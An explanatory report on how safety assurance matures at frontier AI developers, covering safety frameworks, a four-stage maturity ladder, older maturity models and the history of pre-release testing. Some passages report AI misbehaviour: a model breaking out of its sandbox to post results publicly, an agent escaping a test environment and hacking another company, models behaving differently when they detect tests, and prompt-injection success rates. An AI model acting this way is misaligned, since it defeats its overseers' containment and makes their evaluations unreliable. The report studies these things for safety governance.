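# How safety assurance at frontier AI developers matures: stages, indicators and causes

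## What counts as mature safety assurance?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or models close to them. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that the risks of these models are acceptable. It doesn't include the safeguards themselves, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, but it does include testing how often the filter fails and the procedure for acting on the results. At first this work consisted mostly of testing finished models shortly before release. Since 2023 developers have added written policies, checks during training, monitoring of models in use and, more recently, some outside review. Whether this makes safety assurance mature depends on how maturity is defined.

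### The basic terms

Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model by ability, as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It counts as developers the companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what they can do. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic AI risk, uses computing power instead. According to the statute's text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million. The choice of definition probably matters little for the biggest companies, but it could matter for a firm that reaches high capability with less computing power, because the law's definition would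 miss it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before the company releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

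A system card is the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes at release. Senate Bill 53 requires a similar document, called a transparency report. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish it before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. Every frontier developer must include basic items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

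A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It goes further than a report of results because it shows which tests support which conclusions. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is still building towards such arguments and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

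The term safety management system also comes from older industries. It means a continuous, organisation-wide arrangement of policy, risk management, assurance and safety promotion. US commercial airlines must have one by law. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that assurance is the most active part of the system from day to day, because some hazards only become apparent once an aircraft is flying. Airlines therefore have to monitor their operations, assess what they find and correct any deficiencies.

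Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before its public release. Brundage and colleagues count this use as deployment. Senate Bill 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, though it separately requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks. A company that promises to test every model "before deployment" may therefore mean before its own engineers rely on it, or only before customers do.

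### One test at four stages

Maturity is the degree to which an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves its processes instead of depending on particular people and occasions. Formal maturity models vary in how many levels they use. Here we use four stages: ad hoc, defined, built in and managed. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model has biological knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

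At the *ad hoc* stage, a few biologists test the finished model in the week before launch. They may be skilled and find something important, but their questions depend on who was free that week, nobody has decided beforehand what answer would be alarming, and the launch date is already set. If the one employee who knows the biologists leaves, the next model may not be tested at all. By 2024, practice had moved beyond this basic form, at least at the largest companies. OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on its model GPT-4o, with access to snapshots from different stages of training over several months.

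At the *defined* stage, a written policy specifies when the test takes place and which result matters. Specifying the result is harder than it looks. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Without a baseline, two careful testers could disagree about the same transcript because only one of them discounts answers a search engine would also have given. Even with a baseline, words like "meaningful" leave much to judgement, so a defined process also has to specify who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board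 oversees the decision.

At the *built in* stage, the company runs the test on checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training, and a bad result can stop the run. Testing at this point lets the company use the result to change the model rather than just delay its launch. Some written rules presuppose this stage, because a company that must have safeguards in place *during* development once a model reaches Critical cannot comply by testing only at the end. Developers have described a similar practice for risks other than biology. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

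At the *managed* stage, the company tracks results, misses and incidents, has someone audit them, and uses them to change the test. Suppose a model passes the biology test, but monitoring later catches a user getting laboratory advice from it that the test should have flagged. A company at this stage does more than block the user, which is all an unmanaged process would involve. It also investigates why the test missed the behaviour, adds the case to the test, and checks whether the test missed the same behaviour in earlier models.

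OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, though again not from biology. The company gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one exercise the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted to a public code repository, as the public benchmark's instructions told participants to do. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, whereas earlier controls had looked at single steps. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged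 those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. This case has most features of the managed stage but lacks the audit, since the account is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI as a whole had not necessarily reached that stage, because a stage describes a particular process. A company can manage one process well while another has hardly left the ad hoc stage. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026. The next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company announced that one of its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

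### Process, evidence and risk

The maturity of a process, the strength of the evidence it produces, and the amount of risk that remains are different things that are easy to confuse.

The imaginary company might test biology with multiple-choice questions, run the test on every checkpoint, log each result and have the logs audited. Its process would be mature but its evidence weak, because a model that can answer questions about pathogens may not be able to help a novice through months of laboratory work. Another company might run a single uplift trial, in which some novices attempt relevant tasks with the model's help and others without it. That would be better evidence from a less mature process. Developers often combine methods. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included uplift trials with novices, tests of whether the model could automate work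 on acquiring pathogens, and a public benchmark of biology questions.

Evidence can also weaken while the process stays the same, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In OpenAI's alignment tests, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better under observation. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models, but it was a poor guide to how often each would misbehave. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a company that repeats last year's test could learn less from it.

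The remaining risk depends on further things: what the model can do, who tries to misuse it, and how well the safeguards hold. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how risk can grow while the process improves. Let the expected number of harmful successes in a year be

attempts × share of attempts in which the model is able to help × share that gets past the safeguards.

In the first year, the company is at the ad hoc stage. There are 1,000 attempts, the model can help in 1% of them, and half of those get past the safeguards, which gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5. By the second year, the company has built testing into training and uses the results to repair its safeguards, so only 10% get through. But the new model can help in 20% of attempts, which gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20. Expected harm is four times as large, even though the share getting past the safeguards has fallen to a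 fifth of what it was. For a fixed number of attempts, risk falls only if that share shrinks by a larger factor than capability grows. The example is, if anything, optimistic, because it assumes that a better process turns directly into better safeguards. A firm with a careless process may also endanger nobody if its model is weak.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real models, but the direction of the first change is visible. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for biological risk, and later described its deep research system, before safeguards, as close to being able to help novices meaningfully. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The process worked, in that the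 tests led to action before release. But the results also meant that the companies could no longer offer the simplest reassurance, that the model was not capable enough to matter. It is unclear whether the added protections fully made up for the added ability. Bengio and colleagues write that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain. They cite tests of a different kind of attack, in which attackers inserted hidden instructions into a model's input and succeeded about half the time when given ten tries.

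A model's capabilities can also outgrow the written process. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

### Written, done and verified

For any part of a process, one can ask whether the developer has written it down, whether the developer does it, and whether anyone else has verified that it is done. In the biology example, the developer might promise in its policy to test every checkpoint, but staff might skip two in a busy month. An outsider would learn of this only by comparing the training logs with the test records.

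Most public evidence concerns what developers have written. Anyone can compare their published frameworks, but these describe measures that developers "intend to implement", as Bengio and colleagues put it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, scores companies on quotations from these texts. One developer received 5% for its assurance processes, and under some criteria the raters found no relevant quotation. Such a score is informative about commitments, but it depends on what a company writes, however much or little it tests. The wording of a commitment also matters. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows assessment during training without promising it.

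The main sources on what developers actually do are the developers themselves, in system cards and in incident reports like the one from July 2026. These are worth taking seriously, particularly when a company reports something embarrassing, but the company has chosen what to include. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework and, as a separate duty, to implement it and comply with it. California's attorney general alleged a gap between the two when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and the complaint calls its promises about safety deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has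 since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Neither the allegations nor OpenAI's denial establishes what the company did.

Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, means confirming whether a specific claim is true. It needs access that outsiders seldom have. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a biology test might help someone build a weapon. That is a reason to let trusted outsiders see the details privately. An early step is OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it announced in *Our first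 phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors would get access to model checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the responsible engineers, as each evaluation requires. The assessors' reports were still to come.

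## What stages does the path to maturity pass through?

The four stages in the biology example (ad hoc, defined, built in and managed) are a simplified version of older tools called maturity models. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (2011), a literature review, defines these as multistage models of how organisations typically develop their capabilities. Many look alike, with four or five levels, but they don't all measure the same thing, so a company could rank high on one and low on another.

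### Four older ladders

Philip Crosby, an American quality manager, published his Quality Management Maturity Grid in 1979. Its five stages are uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. According to C2 Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid*, a short summary on a programmers' site, a company rates itself in six categories, including management's understanding of quality, how the company handles problems, and the cost of quality as a percentage of sales. Crosby meant companies to use the grid to compare their present position with their past and intended ones, and to choose a direction. Most of the ratings are judgements, though an accountant could check the cost figure. Each category has its own row, so a company can reach "wisdom" in one and only "awakening" in another.

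Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted this approach to software under Watts Humphrey, who took it to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre with US defence funding, in 1986. There it became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) write in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* that the SEI began this work after a request for a way to assess the federal government's software contractors. Bill Curtis later gave a different account in *A Mature View of the CMM*, a reply to the critic James Bach. He denies that the original purpose was to judge bidders, and begins his account with Humphrey's efforts to understand why some IBM projects succeeded and others failed. The accounts are compatible if the ideas came from IBM and the demand came from the government. But the two uses conflict, because a company trying to improve has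 reason to be frank about weaknesses that it would have reason to hide when bidding for a contract.

The model has five levels:

1. *Initial*: the organisation has few defined processes, and success depends on individual effort.
2. *Repeatable*: basic project management lets it repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. *Defined*: it has a documented standard process, which every project adapts to its own needs.
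4. *Managed*: it collects detailed measurements and uses them to control the process and the quality of the product.
5. *Optimizing*: it uses those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving the process.

Each level above the first contains several "key process areas", such as peer review at level 3 and defect prevention at level 5. There are 18 in all. An organisation reaches a level only by meeting every goal in every area of that level. The model measures how predictable an organisation's results are, chiefly in cost, schedule and quality. If ten similar projects are due on 1 May, a mature organisation should finish most of them close to that date, while an immature one will miss it by widely varying amounts.

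Paulk and colleagues accept that results vary more when a system is unprecedented, which matters for AI because each new frontier model is unprecedented to some extent. They also call levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory", with too few examples to generalise from, and explain that they defined these levels partly by analogy with other industries. The top levels of the best-known maturity scale were therefore at first largely a reasoned guess.

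The safety culture ladder measures attitudes and behaviour that procedures show poorly. The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they treat information, especially unwelcome information. In a pathological organisation managers punish people who report problems, in a bureaucratic one reports tend to get stuck, and in a generative one managers look for reports and act on them. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil industry, developed this into five steps: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A reactive company works hard on safety after each accident. A calculative company has safety systems and collects plenty of data, but treats safety mainly as a matter of operating those systems. An AI developer with impressive procedures could still stop at this step if an engineer who noticed a faulty test thought it wiser to keep quiet. Assessors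 of safety culture rely heavily on questionnaires and group discussions, and researchers have compared few of these tools with companies' incident rates.

Aviation regulators ask more directly whether a safety process works. The *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) from SM ICG, an international group of regulators, has inspectors judge each part of a safety management system on four points. A part is *present* if the organisation has documented it, and *suitable* if it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks. It is *operating* if people use it and it produces an output, and *effective* if it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety. The British regulator, the CAA, treats the first two as tests of compliance and the last two as tests of performance. The Australian regulator, CASA, has made the tool an official form, according to its *Safety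 Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool and Guidance*.

Failing has different consequences at each step. Under the tool's guidance, a regulator should refuse initial approval unless every process is present and suitable. Once the system is functioning, an inspector should issue a formal finding against a process that isn't operating. If a process operates but isn't effective, the inspector may only suggest improvements. The regulators evidently thought it reasonable to require that a process operates, and much harder to require that it is effective. They also advise inspectors to reconsider suitability whenever the organisation changes, which for an AI developer could mean with every new model.

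### Two ways to build a ladder

The designer of a maturity model can first decide the number and meaning of the levels, then write questions that place an organisation on one of them. Alternatively, the designer can start with the indicators, collecting many observable practices from many organisations, grouping those that tend to occur together, and turning the groups into levels. One statistical method for this comes from school testing, where it sorts questions by difficulty. If nearly all companies have a written policy but only a few close their corrective actions on time, the policy counts as easier and belongs on a lower level than timely closure.

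The CMM mixed the two. Humphrey's levels came first. According to Curtis, the SEI then filled them with practices gathered from company assessments and public workshops, and more than 500 software professionals reviewed each new version.

Starting from indicators would be difficult for frontier AI, although it sounds more scientific. There are only the twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to study, so a change at one or two of them could move a practice from one level to another. Most of the revealing practices are also invisible from outside. And a practice may be rare because it is useless rather than advanced. Fixing the levels first avoids these problems, but it builds in the designer's own beliefs about how organisations change. *Assessing Organizational Capabilities*, a review of 24 maturity grids, pays particular attention to such beliefs in the wording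 of the ratings. It also observes that people very often develop new grids from scratch, which makes it harder to learn from the old ones.

### Is there a ladder for frontier developers?

A brief literature search found no maturity model specifically for safety assurance at frontier AI developers, though it may have missed one. There are many related models. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) notes that most writing on AI maturity deals with an organisation's readiness for AI, in areas such as technology, data, culture and ethics. The five levels of the *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) cover governance, staff training and impact assessment, but for organisations in general.

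Maturity models for companies that use AI agents come closer. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes one with five levels across twelve areas of governance. In simulations, higher maturity was linked to fewer risk incidents, but this is weak support because the results depend on what the designers assume about how governance affects incidents. *The CASE Framework* also objects that such models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them, but not whether they are the right ones ("suitable", in aviation's terms).

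*AgentStripes* (2026), which has eight levels from 0 to 7, has stricter standards of evidence. Documents and code are enough to reach levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 the safety behaviours must appear in actual runs, and level 7 requires tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor. However, it rates a single release of an AI agent, and a company with poor habits can still produce a well-made release. Two other schemes look at frontier developers themselves, but neither describes the stages through which a developer's own processes mature. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an outside audit can give, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' safety practices.

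To validate such a ladder, researchers would have to show that different assessors give the same company the same rating, that companies acquire the practices in roughly the order of the levels, and that higher ratings are associated with less harm.

### Four stages for safety assurance

The four stages are therefore an explanatory synthesis, and nobody has validated them either. The synthesis starts by fixing the levels. *Ad hoc* corresponds to the CMM's initial level. *Defined* corresponds roughly to what aviation calls "present" and "suitable". It is weaker than the CMM level of the same name, at which projects are also expected to follow the standard process. *Built in* corresponds to aviation's "operating", but also requires the process to act at points where it can still change the outcome. *Managed* combines the CMM's two highest levels with aviation's requirement that the process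 be effective, and adds an audit. Safety culture has no separate row below, although it affects whether any of the rows can be believed.

| Process | Stage | Observable sign | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ad hoc | Tests depend on who is free before launch | One-off reports with no common format |
| | Defined | A policy sets the tests, their timing and the results that require action | A policy dated before the results |
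| | Built in | Staff test checkpoints, and a bad result can stop training | Training logs that match the test records |
| | Managed | Staff study what the tests missed and change them | A list of misses, each linked to a revised test |
| Decision rights | Ad hoc | Whoever is most senior that day decides | No record, or a note written afterwards |
| | Defined | A document names who may approve or stop a release | The document, with names and deputies |
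| | Built in | Work cannot continue without that person's approval | System permissions and dated approvals, including refusals |
| | Managed | The company compares past decisions with later events and corrects its criteria | Reviews of old decisions and the resulting changes |
| Incident handling | Ad hoc | Engineers repair the fault and move on | Chat messages, if anything |
| | Defined | A procedure sets out what counts as an incident and whom to tell | The procedure and a reporting form |
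| | Built in | Monitoring raises alerts, and staff practise the response | Time-stamped alerts and reports of drills |
| | Managed | Investigators find causes and follow corrections until they work | Corrective actions with owners, closing dates and repeat tests |
| Independent review | Ad hoc | A colleague or invited expert takes a look when there is time | An informal note |
| | Defined | A charter sets the reviewers' scope, access and independence | The charter and a yearly plan |
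| | Built in | Reviewers examine raw records at fixed points, before the decision | Access logs and reports dated before the decision |
| | Managed | The company acts on findings, and someone checks the reviewers too | Closed findings and the results of repeat audits |

Independent review here includes internal audit, meaning checks by employees who did not do the work and don't report to those who did.

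A company could copy most of the "defined" entries from existing texts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample text, contains a decision process that compares test results with tiers of risk and adds a safety margin when the results are uncertain. For incidents, its table of contents lists notifications, public transparency and protection for employees against retaliation. A developer that adopted all this would reach the defined stage in two or three rows almost immediately. The later stages take longer to reach and are harder to fake because they need records that accumulate only through use.

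### A developer with an uneven profile

Imagine a developer that tests every checkpoint for dangerous biological knowledge and once paused a training run because of the result. Its testing is built in. It also has a sensible incident procedure, with a form and a telephone number, though nobody has practised it, so its handling of incidents is defined. Its internal audit is ad hoc. It consists of one engineer who reads through the test logs when she has a free afternoon, and she helped to write the test. (Decision rights are left out to keep the example short.)

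With the stages numbered from 1 to 4, the developer scores 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2. A second developer that is "defined" on all three also averages 2. But the second developer mainly needs to turn its documents into working routines, while the first has a good routine that nobody checks.

A more basic fault of the average is that its numbers are arbitrary. Paulk and colleagues describe the CMM's levels as an ordinal scale, which puts levels in order without fixing the distances between them. The step from ad hoc to defined therefore need not be as large as the step from defined to built in. If the first three stages count as 1, 2 and 4, the first developer averages 2.33 and ranks above the second, which still has 2. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, the first averages 2.67 and ranks below the second, which now has 3. Both numberings preserve the order of the stages, so which developer ranks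 higher depends on a choice that no fact about the developers can settle.

AIA, AIA-B, AIA-C, ASD and GAMA's *Implementing a Safety Management System in Design, Manufacturing and Maintenance Organizations* (2025), an aviation standard, adds a fifth level, excellence, to the regulators' four. It divides the system into twelve elements and sets the system's overall level at that of its lowest element, rather than averaging them. By this rule, the first developer is ad hoc and the second is defined.

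A weak audit lowers confidence in a company's other ratings, even if the company tests every checkpoint, and no amount of extra testing makes up for that. Suppose an update changes the format of the model's answers, so the scoring program can no longer read them and records each one as "no dangerous knowledge". The dashboard shows no problem for three months. The engineer who might have noticed is busy, and she may overlook the same problem because she wrote part of the scoring program. Without a working audit, the claim that testing is built in comes only from the people who do the testing.

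The rule also loses information, because it gives this developer the same rating as one that is ad hoc in everything, and it would show no progress if the developer spent a year making its incident handling excellent. Curtis reports that the SEI trained its evaluators to compare bidders by their profiles of strengths and weaknesses and not to score levels at all. *AgentStripes* offers a compromise in which a release needs both a sufficient total score and a minimum standard in each safety behaviour. For frontier developers, the most informative choice is probably to publish the profile with the lowest element beside it as a warning. The single level is useful mainly to someone who has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as a regulator or a large customer.

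### Do the stages have a fixed order?

According to *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bach and other critics of the CMM argued that parts of the same organisation usually operate at different levels, and that progress is rarely as orderly as a model implies. A profile answers the first objection by letting each process have its own stage, but the second is harder to answer.

Paulk and colleagues call skipping levels "counterproductive", but they allow that an organisation at level 1 can profit from practices that belong to level 3 or even 5. They worry about how such practices fare in a crisis. Curtis writes, for example, that peer review, in which programmers check one another's work, is among the first things a project drops when its schedule is absurdly short. He adds that experienced consultants teach peer review as soon as they think the organisation can protect it, whatever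 the organisation's official level. An AI developer could likewise learn something from testing model checkpoints before it has a written policy. But if a rival released a model and the developer brought its own launch forward by a month, nobody could point to a rule when someone proposed skipping the tests.

This reply justifies some of the order, because an auditor can't check whether a company followed a rule that doesn't exist, and a company can't track a trend in test results if the test changes every time. But those dependencies hold only within a single process, so they aren't a reason to finish testing before starting work on incidents, or to bring in outside reviewers last.

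Jason Yip, quoted in the software consulting article *Maturity Model*, makes the sharper objection that most maturity models suggest a poor order for learning, because they usually run from easy to hard, while the best path may begin with something difficult. Giving a named person the power to stop a launch is difficult, since it takes power away from people who have it. A developer might still be wise to do that first, because otherwise its early test results could accumulate with no one obliged to act on them. The only good answer seems to be to treat the stages as a description of how well a process works and to plan the order of improvements separately. The objection is especially serious for ladders built by clustering indicators, because that method sorts practices by difficulty.

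### What happens when a level becomes a target?

Once a level has a name, managers can make the name their goal. Curtis recalls executives of respected companies in the early 1990s repeating "Level 5 by 1995!" As the date approached, they lowered their target to level 2 or 3. He saw such programmes turn into exercises in answering "yes" to the assessors' questions. When the assessors returned, both the improvement team and the company wanted the higher rating, so nobody had an interest in finding real problems, and the answers became "canned". His account carries weight because he co-wrote the model and was defending it in the article. The trouble had started even earlier. Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often mistook the SEI's first questionnaire for the model itself.

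Aviation regulators have the same worry. SM ICG recommends against scoring safety management systems and warns that scores may encourage behaviour that undermines a good safety culture. If regulators still want scores, it advises them to give disproportionately more points for effectiveness than for the lower steps, and never to use the total as a pass mark. Curtis proposes letting organisations show progress in single process areas, so that they have something to report before they reach the next level.

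These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. A developer can inflate a profile of four processes much as it can inflate a single grade, and frontier developers have investors, customers and legislators to impress. The choice of evidence probably matters more than the form of the rating. Companies will write policy documents if assessors accept them as proof, but if assessors ask to see a training run that the company stopped, or a corrective action that someone tested again six months later, the easiest way to produce the evidence is more often to do the work. A company could still stage a harmless pause to create a record, so assessors would have to choose which records to examine.

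## How did developers get from product testing to published safety frameworks?

In 2019, a developer worried about a new model had to invent a way of deciding whether to release it. By 2025, twelve developers had published rules for that decision. Testing and decision rights at the leading companies had moved from the ad hoc stage to the defined stage, at least in their written policies.

### Two releases before there were rules

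In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but released only a much smaller version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and intended the intervals to give people time to study each version before the next.

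Four American research groups worked with OpenAI during this period. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas worked on detecting machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that the partners' findings could still change its plan to release the full model. The partners therefore had some influence, but OpenAI hadn't specified what finding would be bad enough to change the plan.

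This mattered because the findings were mixed. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Its own detector reached about 95% in November, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model, but a more cautious company could have worried about the larger increase over the medium version. The release may well have been right, since OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and several other groups had already reproduced the model. But there was no standard for release, so nobody could say whether GPT-2 had passed or failed.

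The tests before GPT-4 involved many more people. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They red-teamed the model in several rounds, looking for flaws as an attacker would, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it and improve its safeguards. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching the model in March 2023, according to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

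Some of this testing was quite systematic. The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. It also gave vague or wrong answers, especially to requests for long instructions. OpenAI had built automated tests to compare checkpoints during training, but these covered breaches of its content policy, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. For the more severe risks, it still relied mainly on experts and the questions they thought of.

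The experts had limited power, and OpenAI's description of the testing doesn't mention them having any say over the launch date. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help. It found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task, and it never received the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need both fine-tuning access and the final version before anyone could reliably judge the launched model, but it launched without providing either. OpenAI had also hired forecasters, who predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce the risk of a race between developers, but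 it didn't wait that long.

### From promises to policies

Several companies then promised to do regularly what OpenAI had done once. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to internal and external testing before release (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023), covering misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). They also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September.

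These promises weren't binding, and they applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, as the legal news site JD Supra points out, so products already on sale were exempt. More importantly, a company could test a model, publish alarming results and still release it without breaking its promise.

As a remedy, METR proposed in 2023 that a developer decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, and not proceed past that point until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The important change was that the company now chose the consequence of a test result before it knew the result.

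The British government took up the idea a month later. It had asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, and it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) to help readers judge them. Six of the document's nine processes came from the July commitments. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for METR's approach. The government presented all nine as options and required none of them, but some of its suggestions were demanding. It wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested that companies start to act at a lower threshold, because a model might otherwise pass the dangerous level between two tests, and that they inform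 the authorities when a model reached a threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which it labelled a beta version, followed in December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI itself would grade a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after adding safeguards. According to the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

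At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the same month, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Before the summit, only a few unusually worried companies published frameworks, but the agreement made publication an expectation that signatories could visibly fail to meet. METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025 and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. That left six of the twenty signatories with no comparable document in METR's count.

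### How a threshold is supposed to work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the frameworks as having an "if-then" structure. If a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards, and a further rule determines what happens if it doesn't. Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons, CBRN-3, is an example of this structure. The details below come mostly from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

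1. *The threshold.* A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The wording that METR quoted in March 2025 also gave a baseline. It compared what attackers could do with full access to the model with what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge at the start.

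2. *The test.* Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed fully. This is so if the model represents at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), or if six months of improvements have accumulated. A model with three times the effective compute after five months therefore wouldn't need a full assessment, unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for one. A month later it would. In the full assessment, researchers test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might steal the model or find a way round its refusals. They also give it tools and expert prompts.

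3. *The safeguard.* A model at the threshold needs what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protection (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). One part makes the model harder to misuse. The other makes it harder to steal.

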